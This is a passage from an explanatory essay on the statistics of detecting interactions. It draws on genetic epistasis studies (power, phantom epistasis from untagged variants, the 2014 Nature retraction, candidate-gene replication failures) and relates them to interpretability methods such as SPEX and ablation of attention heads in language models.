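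Suppose a grower measures N plants, a quarter of them in each cell of the plant table, and heights within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of variant A is the difference between the N/2 plants that have it and the N/2 that lack it. Its standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction combines four averages, each from only N/4 plants, so its standard error is

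√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times the sample, and one half as large needs 16 times. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers half the main effect a reasonable default size for an interaction. For example, a treatment that adds 25 points in one group and 15 in another has an average effect of 20 and an interaction of 10, so the interaction needs 16 times the sample. If the treatment adds 30 and 10, the interaction is 20 and needs 4 times the sample. If it adds 40 and 0, the interaction is 40 and needs no more data than the main effect. In the plant example, the average effect of A is 4.5 cm and the interaction is 5 cm, so the interaction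 needs about 3 times the sample.

These figures also depend on what "main effect" means. If it means the effect of A in plants without B, its estimate uses only half the plants. Measuring it therefore takes a larger sample, and an interaction of the same size needs only twice that sample.

Most studies aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At P < 0.05, this requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. At the Bonferroni thresholds in the table, it requires 6.2 standard errors for single SNPs and 8.1 for pairs. The required sample grows with the square of these numbers, so testing pairs instead of single SNPs requires only 1.7 times the sample, even though there are 264,000 times as many tests. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, the required sample grows by another factor of 16, for a total of about 28.

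### Imperfect markers and rare combinations

When a measured SNP tags the true cause imperfectly, some people who carry the cause end up in the wrong group, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Vukcevic, Hechter and colleagues (2011), in *Disease Model Distortion in Association Studies*, show that for small effects it shrinks in proportion to r, the correlation between the marker and the cause. Detecting a main effect then takes 1/r² times the sample that would be needed if the cause were measured directly. An interaction is a difference between differences, so it shrinks by both r and r′, the correlation for the second marker, and the sample needed grows by a factor of 1/(rr′)². If r² is 0.5 for both markers, a main effect needs twice the sample and an interaction needs four times, so the ratio between the two sample sizes rises from 16 to 32.

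Actual studies may lose less signal than this. Vukcevic and colleagues simulated dominant and recessive effects at single SNPs, which fade at the same rate as interactions, and found that the SNPs that passed the scan were often closely correlated with the causal variant. But Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013) found in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability* that when the correlation is weak, the remaining signal looks more additive than the underlying biology. A scan that finds only additive effects is therefore weak evidence that there are no interactions.

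The same algebra should apply to a regression on learned features if a sparse autoencoder's feature only partly matches the direction the network uses, though this is an inference.

The rarity of joint occurrence can increase the data needed even more. If two features are independent and each is active on 1% of tokens, a million tokens contain 10,000 examples of each feature but only 100 of the pair. By the algebra above, when features are independent, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect of A takes 1/(q(1 − q)) times as much data as detecting the main effect, where q is how often B is active. This multiplier is 4 when q is 50%, 21 when it is 5% and 101 when it is 1%. When q is 1%, an interaction half as large takes about 400 times as much data.

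In genetics, recessive variants have the same problem, because a person needs two copies of each to show the effect. In Listopad and colleagues' simulations of recessive variants, an average of only 2.6 people in 1,000 carried an interacting combination. Murk and DeWan avoided the rarest combinations by leaving out SNPs whose less common letter had a frequency below 15%. An interpretability researcher can do better by looking for prompts that activate both features or by switching the features on directly.

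### Why weak searches exaggerate what they find

Gelman gives the example of a study with 80% power to detect its main effect. If an interaction is half as large and its estimate has twice the standard error, the true interaction is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the study has about a 10% chance of detecting it. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at P < 0.05, so an accurate estimate can't be significant. Significant estimates with the correct sign average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. Nearly 4% of all significant estimates have the wrong sign.

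Low power also raises the share of findings that are false. Suppose one pair in 1,000 interacts. At P < 0.05 and 10% power, a search of a million pairs finds 100 of the 1,000 real interactions and about 50,000 false ones. A Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false ones, but the real interactions that pass are more likely to be overestimated. In the search of 1.4 × 10¹¹ pairs, an estimate must exceed 7.3 standard errors to pass. An interaction whose true size is 4 standard errors has about one chance in 1,900 of passing, and if it does, its estimate will be nearly twice the true value. Anyone who uses the published estimate to plan a replication will recruit less than a third of the people needed.

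### Power in a deterministic network

An interaction measured on a single prompt has no sampling error, so statistical power matters only when the claim covers a whole behaviour and the tested prompts are a sample of the prompts it covers. In Mahale's experiments, for example, changing the random seed changes only which prompts are selected.

The factor of 16 need not apply here, because an experimenter can run the same prompt through all four cells of the table, and whatever makes one prompt easier than another cancels out. In a genetic study, each person belongs to only one cell, so differences between people add noise to every comparison. With the same prompts in every cell, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the interaction across n prompts. A dozen prompts may be enough if the interaction is nearly the same on every prompt, but even hundreds may be too few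 if it is large on a few prompts and absent from the rest, so researchers have to measure s for each task.

Testing every pair is also feasible when there are few components. Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds on one processor to test Llama-3.1-8B on 120 questions with a chosen set of heads removed. At that rate, removing each pair of its 1,024 heads in turn would take ten days.

Correcting for multiple tests is harder when the search is adaptive. A method like ACDC removes an edge and then tests the next one in the graph that remains, so each result affects which hypothesis comes next. The standard corrections assume that the researcher fixed the list of tests beforehand. Picking the highest-scoring edges also exaggerates their scores, as selection does in genetics. If all scores were pure noise, the highest among the 32,491 edges would still be about four standard errors above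 zero, and the highest among all pairs of edges would be about six. Selecting edges on one set of prompts and scoring them on another removes this bias.

### Screening on main effects

Geneticists often reduce the number of pairs to test by first testing SNPs one at a time and pairing only those that pass. The *EpiSNPdb* team kept SNPs with P < 0.05. *Genome-wide epistatic expression quantitative trait loci discovery in four human tissues* (Fitzpatrick, Ryan and colleagues, 2015) required each SNP in a pair to have an effect of its own. If 5% of 528,509 SNPs pass, the number of pairs falls by a factor of 400.

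Screening first saves a lot of computing but adds little power. Thresholds change slowly with the number of tests, so running 400 times fewer tests reduces the required sample by only about 20%. The screen may also discard a SNP that interacts. *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association* (Evans, Marchini and colleagues, 2006) found in simulations that when two variants interacted, testing all pairs always gave the most power to detect both.

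The worst case for screening is exclusive or (XOR), in which the outcome changes if exactly one of two things is present. An example is the phrase "never fails to impress", scored by an idealised classifier that gives 1 for praise and 0 for criticism.

| | without "never" | with "never" |
|---|---|---|
| **without "fails to"** | 1 | 0 |
| **with "fails to"** | 0 | 1 |

Each expression lowers the score by 1 without the other and raises it by 1 with it. If each is present half the time, the interaction is 2 but both average effects are zero, so neither expression would pass the screen, however much data there was. Verhoeven, Casella and McIntyre note in *Epistasis: Obstacle or Advantage for Mapping Complex Traits?* (2010) that many consider this the most diabolical kind of interaction. This XOR pattern is less of a problem when both expressions are rare. If "never" is present only 10% of the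 time, the average effect of "fails to" is −0.8, which is easy to detect. XOR is therefore a greater danger with random masking, which keeps each word half the time, than with rare genetic variants.

Ablating components one at a time can miss interacting pairs even when they are not XOR. In DNABERT-2, a screen that kept only rows of weights whose deletion on its own raised the loss by more than 0.05 would have dropped both rows of the strongly interacting pair.

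### SPEX: finding interactions without testing every pair

Language models take inputs of hundreds or thousands of words, and interpretability researchers have developed their own shortcuts for inputs this long. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that an output depends on few interactions (sparsity) and that each involves few words, usually fewer than five. They write the output as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each possible set of words, and look for the few terms with large coefficients.

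First, SPEX generates 256 masks from a random pattern and records the model's output for each. A Fourier transform of these outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups and gives the total for each group. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one, and the group's total is then close to that coefficient's value. To find out which set of words the coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the masks with certain words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. The total changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the switched words. For the set {never, fails}, switching "never" reverses the sign, while switching both words or only "acting" leaves it unchanged.

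Switching one word at a time would take as many rounds as there are words. SPEX instead switches several words at once, chosen according to a BCH code, an error-correcting code from telecommunications, so that the set can be identified from the signs even if noise has corrupted a few of them. It does this with three random patterns. When it identifies a coefficient in one pattern, it subtracts that coefficient from the others, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its group.

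SPEX uses about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n masks, or 38,000 for an input of 1,000 words. Such an input has 499,500 pairs and about 8 × 10¹² sets of five. Earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 features. On longer inputs, Kang and colleagues predicted the model's output under new masks up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. This measures how well the whole sum fits, which does not guarantee that every interaction on the list is real. SPEX can also fail if the interactions are not sparse.

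Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested one interaction experimentally in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. Scoring words separately attributed most of the error to "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the failure rate fell almost to zero. A stronger test would also have replaced four other words, to check whether changing that many was enough by itself.

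### ProxySPEX and the return of screening

ProxySPEX also assumes hierarchy, meaning that when a set of words interacts, its smaller subsets usually matter too. It randomly masks parts of the input and fits gradient-boosted trees to the language model's outputs. These are small decision trees added together, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tasks that Butler and colleagues studied. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX to fit equally well.

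A decision tree chooses one word to split on, then looks for a second word within each branch. It therefore tends to find an interaction only after one of its words has proved useful alone, much like the geneticists' screen. In the XOR example, neither expression alone is useful for the first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by simulating a function made of ten interactions, each among five features, with no smaller effects. The trees fitted it poorly. SPEX does not need the smaller effects, so using trees to get the tenfold saving means missing this kind of interaction.

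To support the assumption of hierarchy, they listed the sets of words with the largest coefficients for some inputs, removed one word at a time from each set, and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list. It was in more than 80% of cases. But the measure also counts single words, which pass whenever the empty set is on the list. In their illustration, the only interaction lacks one of its two single-feature effects, and the score is still 7/8. The 80% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the method's good fit on real inputs also supports the assumption.

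Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to 96 attention heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B. Interactions, mostly between heads in the same layer, accounted for 20% of the variation that ProxySPEX's model captured in the first three layers and 49% in the last three. Some of these interactions may come from the experiment itself. When the researchers removed heads, they scaled up the remaining ones in that layer to compensate, so removing one head changed what the others contributed. But they did this in every layer they tested, so it does not obviously explain the increase with depth.

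### How detection methods perform on simulated traits

Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025) compares a small neural network with linear regression on simulated traits, whose true interactions are known, in up to a million individuals. The network began to capture epistasis when the number of individuals reached about 20% of the number of possible pairs, and captured most of it only when individuals outnumbered pairs. To reach 20% with 528,509 SNPs, a study would need 28 billion people, more than three times the world's population. The simulations had almost no noise and no linkage disequilibrium, so real data would probably require even more people.

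The network needs less data if few variants matter. With 10,000 individuals and 100 relevant variants, it still beat linear regression after Arcadia Science added 400 irrelevant variants, even though the number of individuals was then only 8% of the number of pairs. Discarding variants with weak main effects extended the advantage to 1,000 total variants, where the number of individuals was 2% of the number of pairs, but the advantage disappeared above 5,000 variants. Discarding variants this way worked partly because the relevant ones had main effects as well as interactions.

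Listopad and colleagues compared eight detection methods on 56 simulated datasets, most with 1,000 SNPs and 1,000 people. No method was best for every kind of interaction. PLINK's regression found all the dominant interactions, where one copy of each variant is enough, but only 41% of the XOR interactions and 12% of the multiplicative ones. MDR, which groups genotypes into high and low risk, found about 69% of the XOR interactions.

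False positives were a bigger problem. For dominant interactions in the smaller datasets, PLINK found all the real interactions, but its average F1 score, which combines the share of real interactions found with the share of reported ones that are real, was about 0.01. Together, these results imply that roughly one reported pair in 200 was correct, despite a Bonferroni correction. The correction protects against chance findings only when the P values are accurate, and extreme trait values in these simulations may have distorted them. It also doesn't remove pairs that pass because they are correlated with a real cause.

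The methods disagreed on real data too. Listopad and colleagues analysed behaviour scores from 11,666 children, using 24,699 SNPs on one chromosome. At their looser threshold, each method should produce about 0.5 false positives by chance, but four methods reported 2, 14, 26 and 178 pairs.

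## Genome-wide searches: findings, replications and a retraction

Unlike in a simulation, researchers working with real data don't know which interactions are real, so they usually look for the same interaction in a second group of people. Chance findings rarely replicate, but an interaction that does replicate can still have a purely additive explanation, as happened in the best-known search for epistasis in humans.

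### 501 interactions in human blood

In February 2014, a team led by the geneticist Gibran Hemani published a search for SNPs that interact to influence gene expression, the amount of RNA that cells make from a gene. As Hemani, Powell and colleagues recount in *Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci* (2021), the team tested every pair of 528,509 SNPs against each of 7,339 expression levels in blood from 846 people. The team ran about 10¹⁵ tests and accepted only pairs with P < 2.31 × 10⁻¹⁶. It found 501 pairs, whereas a search of that size should yield 0.24 false pairs on average if no SNPs interacted.

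They then tested these pairs in two other samples, with 2,131 people in total. Correcting for only 501 tests relaxed the significance threshold to P < 0.0001. Thirty pairs passed, whereas fewer than one would have passed by chance alone.

The 471 failures are harder to explain. An interaction strong enough to meet the first threshold should nearly always meet the second in samples this large, if its estimated size was about right. Brown, Buil and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping*, suggested reasons why real interactions might fail to replicate. Most of the pairs joined a SNP near the affected gene (a *cis* variant) to a distant one (a *trans* variant), and trans effects replicate less well than cis effects even when they are additive. The original team had also measured expression with microarrays, which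 are less reliable than RNA sequencing.

### One variant that looks like two

Seven months later, Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, repeated the tests in 450 people with fully sequenced genomes. Many of the interactions replicated strongly. But sequencing also records variants that the original study had not measured, and for each replicated interaction they found a single third variant whose main effect could account for all of it.

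They proposed that the two SNPs flanked the third variant, and that a particular combination of letters at the two SNPs predicted that variant better than either SNP alone. The product term in the regression would then reflect the third variant's additive effect. A new sample from a similar population will have the same linkage disequilibrium, so it will show the same apparent interaction.

Hemani's team replied that this could not explain most of their results. By Brown and colleagues' count, both SNPs were near the gene in only 26 of the 501 pairs. In most of the others, the two SNPs were on different chromosomes, so nothing could lie between them. But when the team added more precisely located additive effects to the models of their own data, the interactions weakened there too.

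### The reanalysis and the retraction

The explanation took years. In *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021), senior author Joseph Powell told Retraction Watch that the team had first sent *Nature* a short addendum in October 2015. Several rounds of peer review followed, along with simulations that required hundreds of billions of tests.

In the reanalysis, Hemani and colleagues took the cis SNP from each of the 501 signals and tested it against every SNP on the other chromosomes. Nearly all of these pairs should show no interaction, but for many of the cis SNPs, the test statistics were much too large. The team traced the problem to unmeasured additive variants near the genes. If such a variant has a large effect and the measured SNP tags it imperfectly, the standard test can produce false interactions between that SNP and others anywhere in the genome. Single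 variants often have large effects on gene expression, which makes them easier to find but also this error more likely.

The team also simulated attempts to replicate these false interactions. SNPs with inflated results in one sample tended to have them in the next, but a particular false pair seldom passed the replication threshold, even at *MBNL1*, a gene for which 5 of the 11 original interactions had replicated. The false effects agreed in direction between samples no more often than expected by chance, whereas the original effects had tended to agree. The flaw therefore explains the false positives better than the 30 replications. Some of those replications may have come from correlated neighbouring variants, as Wood and colleagues proposed, and some may be real interactions.

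In *Retraction Note* (August 2021), Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues express concern that the interactions may have come from inflated statistics rather than biology, but they do not declare all of them false. Thirteen of the fourteen authors agreed to retract. Greg Gibson accepted the new interpretation but opposed the retraction. In a letter to *Nature*, summarised by Retraction Watch, he argued that retracting the paper would discourage scientists from correcting themselves, and that the same standard would require retracting as many as a quarter of the papers in *Nature* and *Science*. By then, other papers had cited the original study 114 times and the reply by Wood and colleagues 63 times.

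Replication guards against chance findings, which are unlikely to recur in a second sample, but not against a bias that both samples share. Wood and colleagues demonstrated this in a sample of 450 people, in which they both replicated the interactions and explained them away.

### A search that checked for a third variant

Brown and colleagues had already included such a check in their search, published in April 2014. They measured the expression of 13,660 genes in cells from 765 female twins. To avoid testing every pair, they first looked for SNPs that affect how much expression varies from person to person. If a variant lowers expression only in people who also carry a certain letter at another SNP, the carriers of that letter include people with high and low expression, so their values are more spread out than other people's. They found SNPs of this kind for 508 genes, and then searched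 the two million letters of DNA around each gene for interacting partners.

| stage | interactions remaining |
|---|---|
| **found in the twins** | 256 |
| **testable in a second sample of 462 people** | 246 |
| **replicated** | 137 |
| **replicated in the same direction** | 131 |
| **still significant after allowing for a third variant** | 57 |

In the last stage, they used the second sample's genome sequences to find every nearby variant with a detectable effect on the gene's expression. When they added these variants to the model one at a time, 74 of the 131 interactions that had passed a conventional replication lost their significance.

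The number of phantom interactions could be higher or lower than 74. Adding a correlated variant to a regression also makes a real interaction harder to detect, so some of the 74 may be real. Some of the remaining 57 could still be phantoms, because a sample of 462 people is too small to reveal every variant with an additive effect, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their data were less accurate for rare variants.

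The replication also showed how much selection had exaggerated the original estimates. Each of the ten strongest replicated interactions explained less than half as much of the variation in expression in the second sample as in the twins. For the gene *TCF19*, the share fell from 58.5% to 7.6%. Brown and colleagues therefore reported effect sizes from the second sample, where the 57 interactions explained 4.3% of the variation on average. They also searched for trans partners, but none replicated.

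### Candidate genes and stress

Psychiatric genetics had a different problem, and replication did expose it. In the 2000s, researchers looked for interactions between *candidate genes*, chosen for their supposed role in the brain, and experiences such as childhood abuse. Most of these claims concern gene–environment interactions rather than epistasis, but researchers test them with the same kind of product term, and the tests have the same low power.

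Duncan and Keller (2011) collected 103 such studies in *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction*. Of the 47 that reported on a new interaction, 45 had a positive result. Of the 37 that tried to replicate an earlier one, only 10 succeeded. The successful replications were smaller, with a median of 154 people compared with 377 for the failures. If the interactions were real, larger studies should have succeeded more often, because they have more statistical power. The most likely explanation is that small studies were published mainly when their results were positive.

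The median study had 345 people. Duncan and Keller calculated that a study of that size had less than a 10% chance of detecting an interaction that explained 0.1% of the variation, which is a fairly large effect for a common variant. Hewitt (2011), in *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, concluded that many of the decade's published findings were probably wrong or misleading.

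The most famous of these claims was the interaction between life stress and a variant of *5-HTT*, in a paper with more than 8,000 citations by 2018. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border and colleagues, 2019) tested it along with the most-studied variants of 15 other candidate genes for depression, using data on roughly 60,000 to 115,000 people from UK Biobank, a British database of genetic and health records. The team registered its plan in advance and ran 32 interaction tests for each variant, half on an additive scale and half on a multiplicative one. None of the 512 tests was significant at the threshold of P < 0.003, although chance alone should have produced one or two significant results.

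Childhood trauma itself raised the odds of depression by 66%, so the data were good enough to detect a real effect of adversity. The interaction between childhood trauma and the *5-HTT* variant had an odds ratio of 0.988, where 1 means no interaction. Border and colleagues also ran simulations to test an objection from defenders of the earlier findings, that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. Even with half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports replaced by coin tosses, they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to find.

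Researchers still report interactions of this kind. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) reviews such claims about exercise. It describes the interactions as biologically plausible, but a large, reproducible interaction with any single common variant as statistically unlikely.

The depression claims failed once larger samples reduced the role of chance. The interactions that Wood and colleagues explained reflected a real additive effect, so larger samples would only have made them more significant.

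### Testing one variant against the whole genome

Biobanks now hold data on hundreds of thousands of people, but a search of all pairs of variants still has little power if each interaction is tiny. Two recent studies instead tested whether a single variant interacts with many others taken together.

Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, calculated a polygenic score for each person, which adds up the estimated separate effects of the person's variants on a trait. They then fitted this model for one SNP at a time:

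trait = α + β × SNP + γ × score + δ × (SNP × score) + ε

If δ is not zero, the SNP has a different effect in people with high scores than in people with low ones.

An invented example shows how much power this can add. Suppose 1,000 variants contribute equally to a score that explains 30% of the variation in a trait, and a one-standard-deviation change in another SNP alters all 1,000 effects by 10%. Together, the interactions explain 0.3% of the variation, but each pair explains only 0.0003%. In 300,000 people, a typical pair would be about 0.95 standard errors from zero, far below the 7.3 needed in a search of all pairs. The interaction with the whole score would be about 30 standard errors from zero, and would need to reach only about 5.5 because there is one test per SNP.

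Testing pairs works better than testing the score if the SNP has a single partner. If one pair accounted for the entire 0.3%, testing that pair would give an effect 30 standard errors from zero, while testing the score would give 0.95. The score also works poorly when the SNP strengthens some effects and weakens others, because the changes cancel out.

*A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* (Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called FAME that avoids this second weakness. FAME treats a SNP's interactions with all other SNPs as random quantities that can be positive or negative, and estimates their variance. A variance above zero means the SNP has some interactions, even if they average to zero.

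| | Fu and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **people** | 291,273 | about 344,000 |
| **traits** | 53 | 97 |
| **SNPs tested** | 15,601 with known effects on a trait | 12.7 million, with or without known effects |
| **interactions found** | 16, in 12 traits | 144, in 52 traits |

Ferreira and colleagues used the standard genome-wide threshold for each trait, P ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸, which would allow about five false interactions across 97 traits. Fu and colleagues also corrected for the number of traits. With that correction, 81 of the 144 interactions remain.

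Both teams took precautions against phantom epistasis. When Fu and colleagues simulated traits without interactions, FAME gave P values that were too small for SNPs chosen for their main effects, as the real ones had been. Removing the additive effects of neighbouring SNPs corrected this and reduced the findings in the real data from 21 to 16. Ferreira and colleagues excluded all variants on the tested SNP's chromosome from the score. They also straightened any overall curve in the relationship between score and trait, so that a problem of scale would not look like an interaction.

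Fu and colleagues found three of their signals by analysing half of their British data, and all three replicated in the other half. They could test five of their 16 main findings in All of Us, an American database, and all five replicated. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But everyone in these comparisons had European ancestry, so their variants are correlated in similar ways, and an overlooked additive effect could also have replicated. The evidence against that possibility comes from the adjustment for neighbouring SNPs and from the simulations.

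Ferreira and colleagues recovered only five of Fu and colleagues' 16 interactions. The results may still be consistent, since the two tests are sensitive to different patterns. Five of the 16 SNPs also had significant interactions on their own chromosome, which Ferreira and colleagues did not test.

### What a pooled result leaves unknown

A SNP that interacts with the rest of the genome could have a few partners or thousands. When Fu and colleagues searched for individual partners, they found significant ones for at most five of their 16 signals. For a variant that affects the level of a liver enzyme, interactions with two plausible partners accounted for less than 1% of the variation that FAME attributed to all its interactions. The rest could come from many weak interactions, but the test cannot identify them.

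Ferreira and colleagues had more success with a second search, in which they paired each of their SNPs with every other SNP in the genome. They found 38 pairwise interactions between common variants, and only six were already known. One of those six is between *ABO*, the gene for blood group, and *FUT2*, which determines whether people release blood-group molecules into their body fluids. Together they affect the level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase in the blood. Physiologists already knew that blood group makes a larger difference to this enzyme in people who release the molecules, apparently because red blood cells of some groups bind the enzyme and help remove it. The statistical interaction therefore agrees with a mechanism supported by independent evidence. The same network includes interactions with three other genes, and their mechanisms are still unknown.

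Searches guided by biology can also report specific pairs. *Epistatic contributions to human traits via transcription factor mechanisms* (2025) lists 535 pairs in which one variant affects how strongly a hormone receptor binds to DNA. It controlled the false discovery rate at 5% separately for each receptor and trait. The rate across the whole list could be higher, because receptors and traits with no real interactions can still add false pairs.

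These findings are compatible with the view that genetic effects on most human traits are additive. Ferreira and colleagues found many interactions for substances in the blood but few or none for complex traits such as height, and they do not expect interactions to improve genetic predictions much. They attribute the result for complex traits to low statistical power, which is plausible but hard to test with current samples.

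### Second looks at a circuit

Interpretability does not seem to have a review like Duncan and Keller's, so the share of published circuits that would replicate is unknown. The nearest counterpart to a re-examined genetic finding is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, known as the indirect object identification circuit. At least two studies re-examined it in 2026.

Both confirmed that the model needs these heads but changed the account of how they work together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues showed that the effect of the heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* showed that the name-copying heads interact with their backups. As with Wood and colleagues, the original measurements largely held up while their interpretation changed. But the follow-up work in genetics made interactions disappear, while these two studies found interactions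 that measuring one head at a time had missed.

In a direct replication, a second team would repeat the original procedure on new prompts and check whether it selects the same heads. Neither study did this, and published replications of this kind appear to be rare. A replication in GPT-2 small would also be narrower than one in genetics, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights. It could test whether the result holds for new prompts, but not whether another network would perform the task in the same way.

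The 2014 case also suggests that two teams could reach the same false finding because they built their prompts from the same flawed template, although this is an inference from genetics and not a demonstrated failure in circuit research. Suppose every prompt follows the pattern "When Ann and Bob met, Bob gave the book to". The repeated name always comes immediately before "gave", so a head that attends to whatever word is in that position would look like one that detects repeated names. Thousands of new prompts with different names would give the same result. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need prompts that put the repeated name somewhere else.

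## How one unmeasured cause can look like two interacting ones

Wood and colleagues traced false interactions between two genetic variants to a third, unmeasured variant. These interactions came from the algebra of regression, so the same error could arise wherever researchers fit product terms to incomplete measurements, including measurements of a neural network's activations.

### The algebra of a hidden cause

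Suppose variant Z makes a plant 5 cm taller and nothing else affects height. A grower has not measured Z, but has measured two harmless markers, A and B. Ignatieva and Ferreira give an example with eight chromosome sets, in which Z occurs exactly when both markers do. With the invented heights added, it looks like this:

| | plants | share carrying Z | extra height |
|---|---|---|---|
| **neither marker** | 2 | 0 | 0 cm |
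| **A only** | 2 | 0 | 0 cm |
| **B only** | 2 | 0 | 0 cm |
| **both markers** | 2 | 1 | 5 cm |

The four-term contrast is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 cm. The grower would conclude that A and B do nothing separately but add 5 cm when combined, although neither has any effect. Measuring Z would not help here, because its column would be identical to the column for the product of A and B, and no regression can separate the effects of two identical columns.

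Z usually matches the markers less neatly. A regression on A, B and their product has four coefficients, counting the constant, so it reproduces the average height in each of the four cells exactly. Each average is the effect of Z, called b, times the share of plants in that cell that carry Z. The product term is therefore

β₁₂ = b × (p_both − p_A only − p_B only + p_neither).

If Z occurs in 90% of plants with both markers, 30% with only A, 20% with only B and 10% with neither, the bracket equals 0.5 and the false interaction is 2.5 cm.

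The formula also shows when the error disappears. If Z is unrelated to the markers, all four shares are equal and cancel. If Z is present exactly when A is, the shares are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also cancel, because A alone captures Z fully. If B is independent of both A and Z, the shares do not depend on B, so they cancel again. *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)* (de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro, 2019) derives the same conditions for ordinary genotypes, in which a person can carry zero, one or two copies of each variant. Phantom epistasis requires the two markers to capture Z imperfectly and all three to be jointly correlated.

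For variables that can take any value, such as activations, the formula becomes

β₁₂ = b × Cov(z, r) / Var(r),

where r is the part of the product x₁x₂ that no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can predict. In the eight-plant example, the best weighted sum of A and B accounts for two thirds of the variation in Z, and the remaining third has exactly the pattern of an interaction.

A and B are uncorrelated in that example, since every combination is equally common. Checking that two markers are independent therefore doesn't rule out a false interaction. De los Campos and colleagues acknowledge that uncorrelated markers can produce one in theory, although elsewhere in the same paper they write that the two SNPs must be correlated. In real genomes, false interactions of this kind come mostly from neighbouring markers that are correlated.

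### Simulations with real genotypes

To find out how often this happens, de los Campos and colleagues simulated a trait using real genotypes from UK Biobank. They picked a position on chromosome 1 at random, gave the variant there a purely additive effect that explained 0.5% or 1% of the trait's variation, and hid that variant from the analysis. In each pair of markers, one was the hidden variant's immediate neighbour and the other lay on the opposite side, at increasing distances. The two nearest markers together explained on average only 15% of the variation in the hidden variant, which left plenty that the product of the two markers could help explain.

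With the largest sample (250,000 people) and a variant that explained 1% of the variation, a test at P < 0.05 found an interaction in up to 28% of cases instead of the expected 5%. The rate was highest when the r² between the two markers was between 0.1 and 0.2. It fell to about 5% when the markers were almost uncorrelated, and also when they were almost identical, because the product of two nearly identical markers adds little information to either one.

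Some geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by testing only pairs with an r² below 0.1. In these simulations that cutoff was too loose, because pairs with an r² between 0.05 and 0.1 still gave many false discoveries in large samples. A cutoff of 0.01 was strict enough. In these data it meant testing only pairs at least 1.5 to 2 million letters of DNA apart, so it would also miss any real interactions between close neighbours.

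The false positives were much rarer with 10,000 people than with 250,000. More data makes the estimate of β₁₂ more precise but does not move it towards zero. A false interaction one standard error from zero in 10,000 people is five standard errors from zero in 250,000, so the chance of calling it significant rises from 17% to nearly 100%. Including thousands of tiny additive effects across the genome in the simulated trait made almost no difference.

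When de los Campos and colleagues moved the second marker to chromosome 2, the test found interactions in about 5% of cases, as it should.

### Inflated tests between chromosomes

That result is compatible with the reanalysis by Hemani and colleagues, who found inflated test statistics for pairs on different chromosomes. A SNP on another chromosome is independent of Z and of the marker near Z, so the expected product term is still zero. But a P value also depends on how much the estimate would vary by chance, and the standard test can miscalculate that variation.

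In an invented example, marker A is present in 20% of people, and half of them also carry Z, which nobody else has. Z raises the expression of a gene by 5 units, and everything else adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of expression is therefore 2.7 among people with A and 1 among everyone else. The standard test assumes the same spread in every group and estimates it at 1.5. Because the more variable group is also the smaller one, the test underestimates the standard error of the interaction by a factor of 1.6. In a large sample, 23% of tests between A and an unrelated SNP will then show an interaction at P < 0.05.

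The error is far worse at strict thresholds. At the 2014 study's cutoff, the test would produce false positives about two billion times as often as it should. Testing A against half a million SNPs on other chromosomes would yield about 0.3 false interactions on average, and that is for just one marker and one gene. If A were present in 80% of people, the more variable group would be the larger one and the test would be too cautious. Hemani and colleagues also show that the statistic can be inflated or deflated, using a simplified model in which the leftover variation is a mixture of a normal and a binomial distribution.

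The size of the additive effect explains most of the difference between the two studies. Z accounts for about 70% of the variation in the invented example, which is extreme even for gene expression. If it accounted for 1%, as in the simulations by de los Campos and colleagues, the false positive rate would be 5.2%, too close to 5% to notice. They also tried a genetic variant that explained half of the variation and still found a rate of about 5% once the two markers were independent, but they averaged over randomly chosen positions. Hemani and colleagues point out that a broad search with a strict threshold tends to select the positions where the inflation is worst. They consider this kind of inflation unlikely to matter much for most complex traits, which lack large additive effects.

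Because an understated standard error only makes chance fluctuations look significant, these false interactions seldom replicate, unlike those caused by a hidden neighbour.

### Searching family trees for the hidden variant

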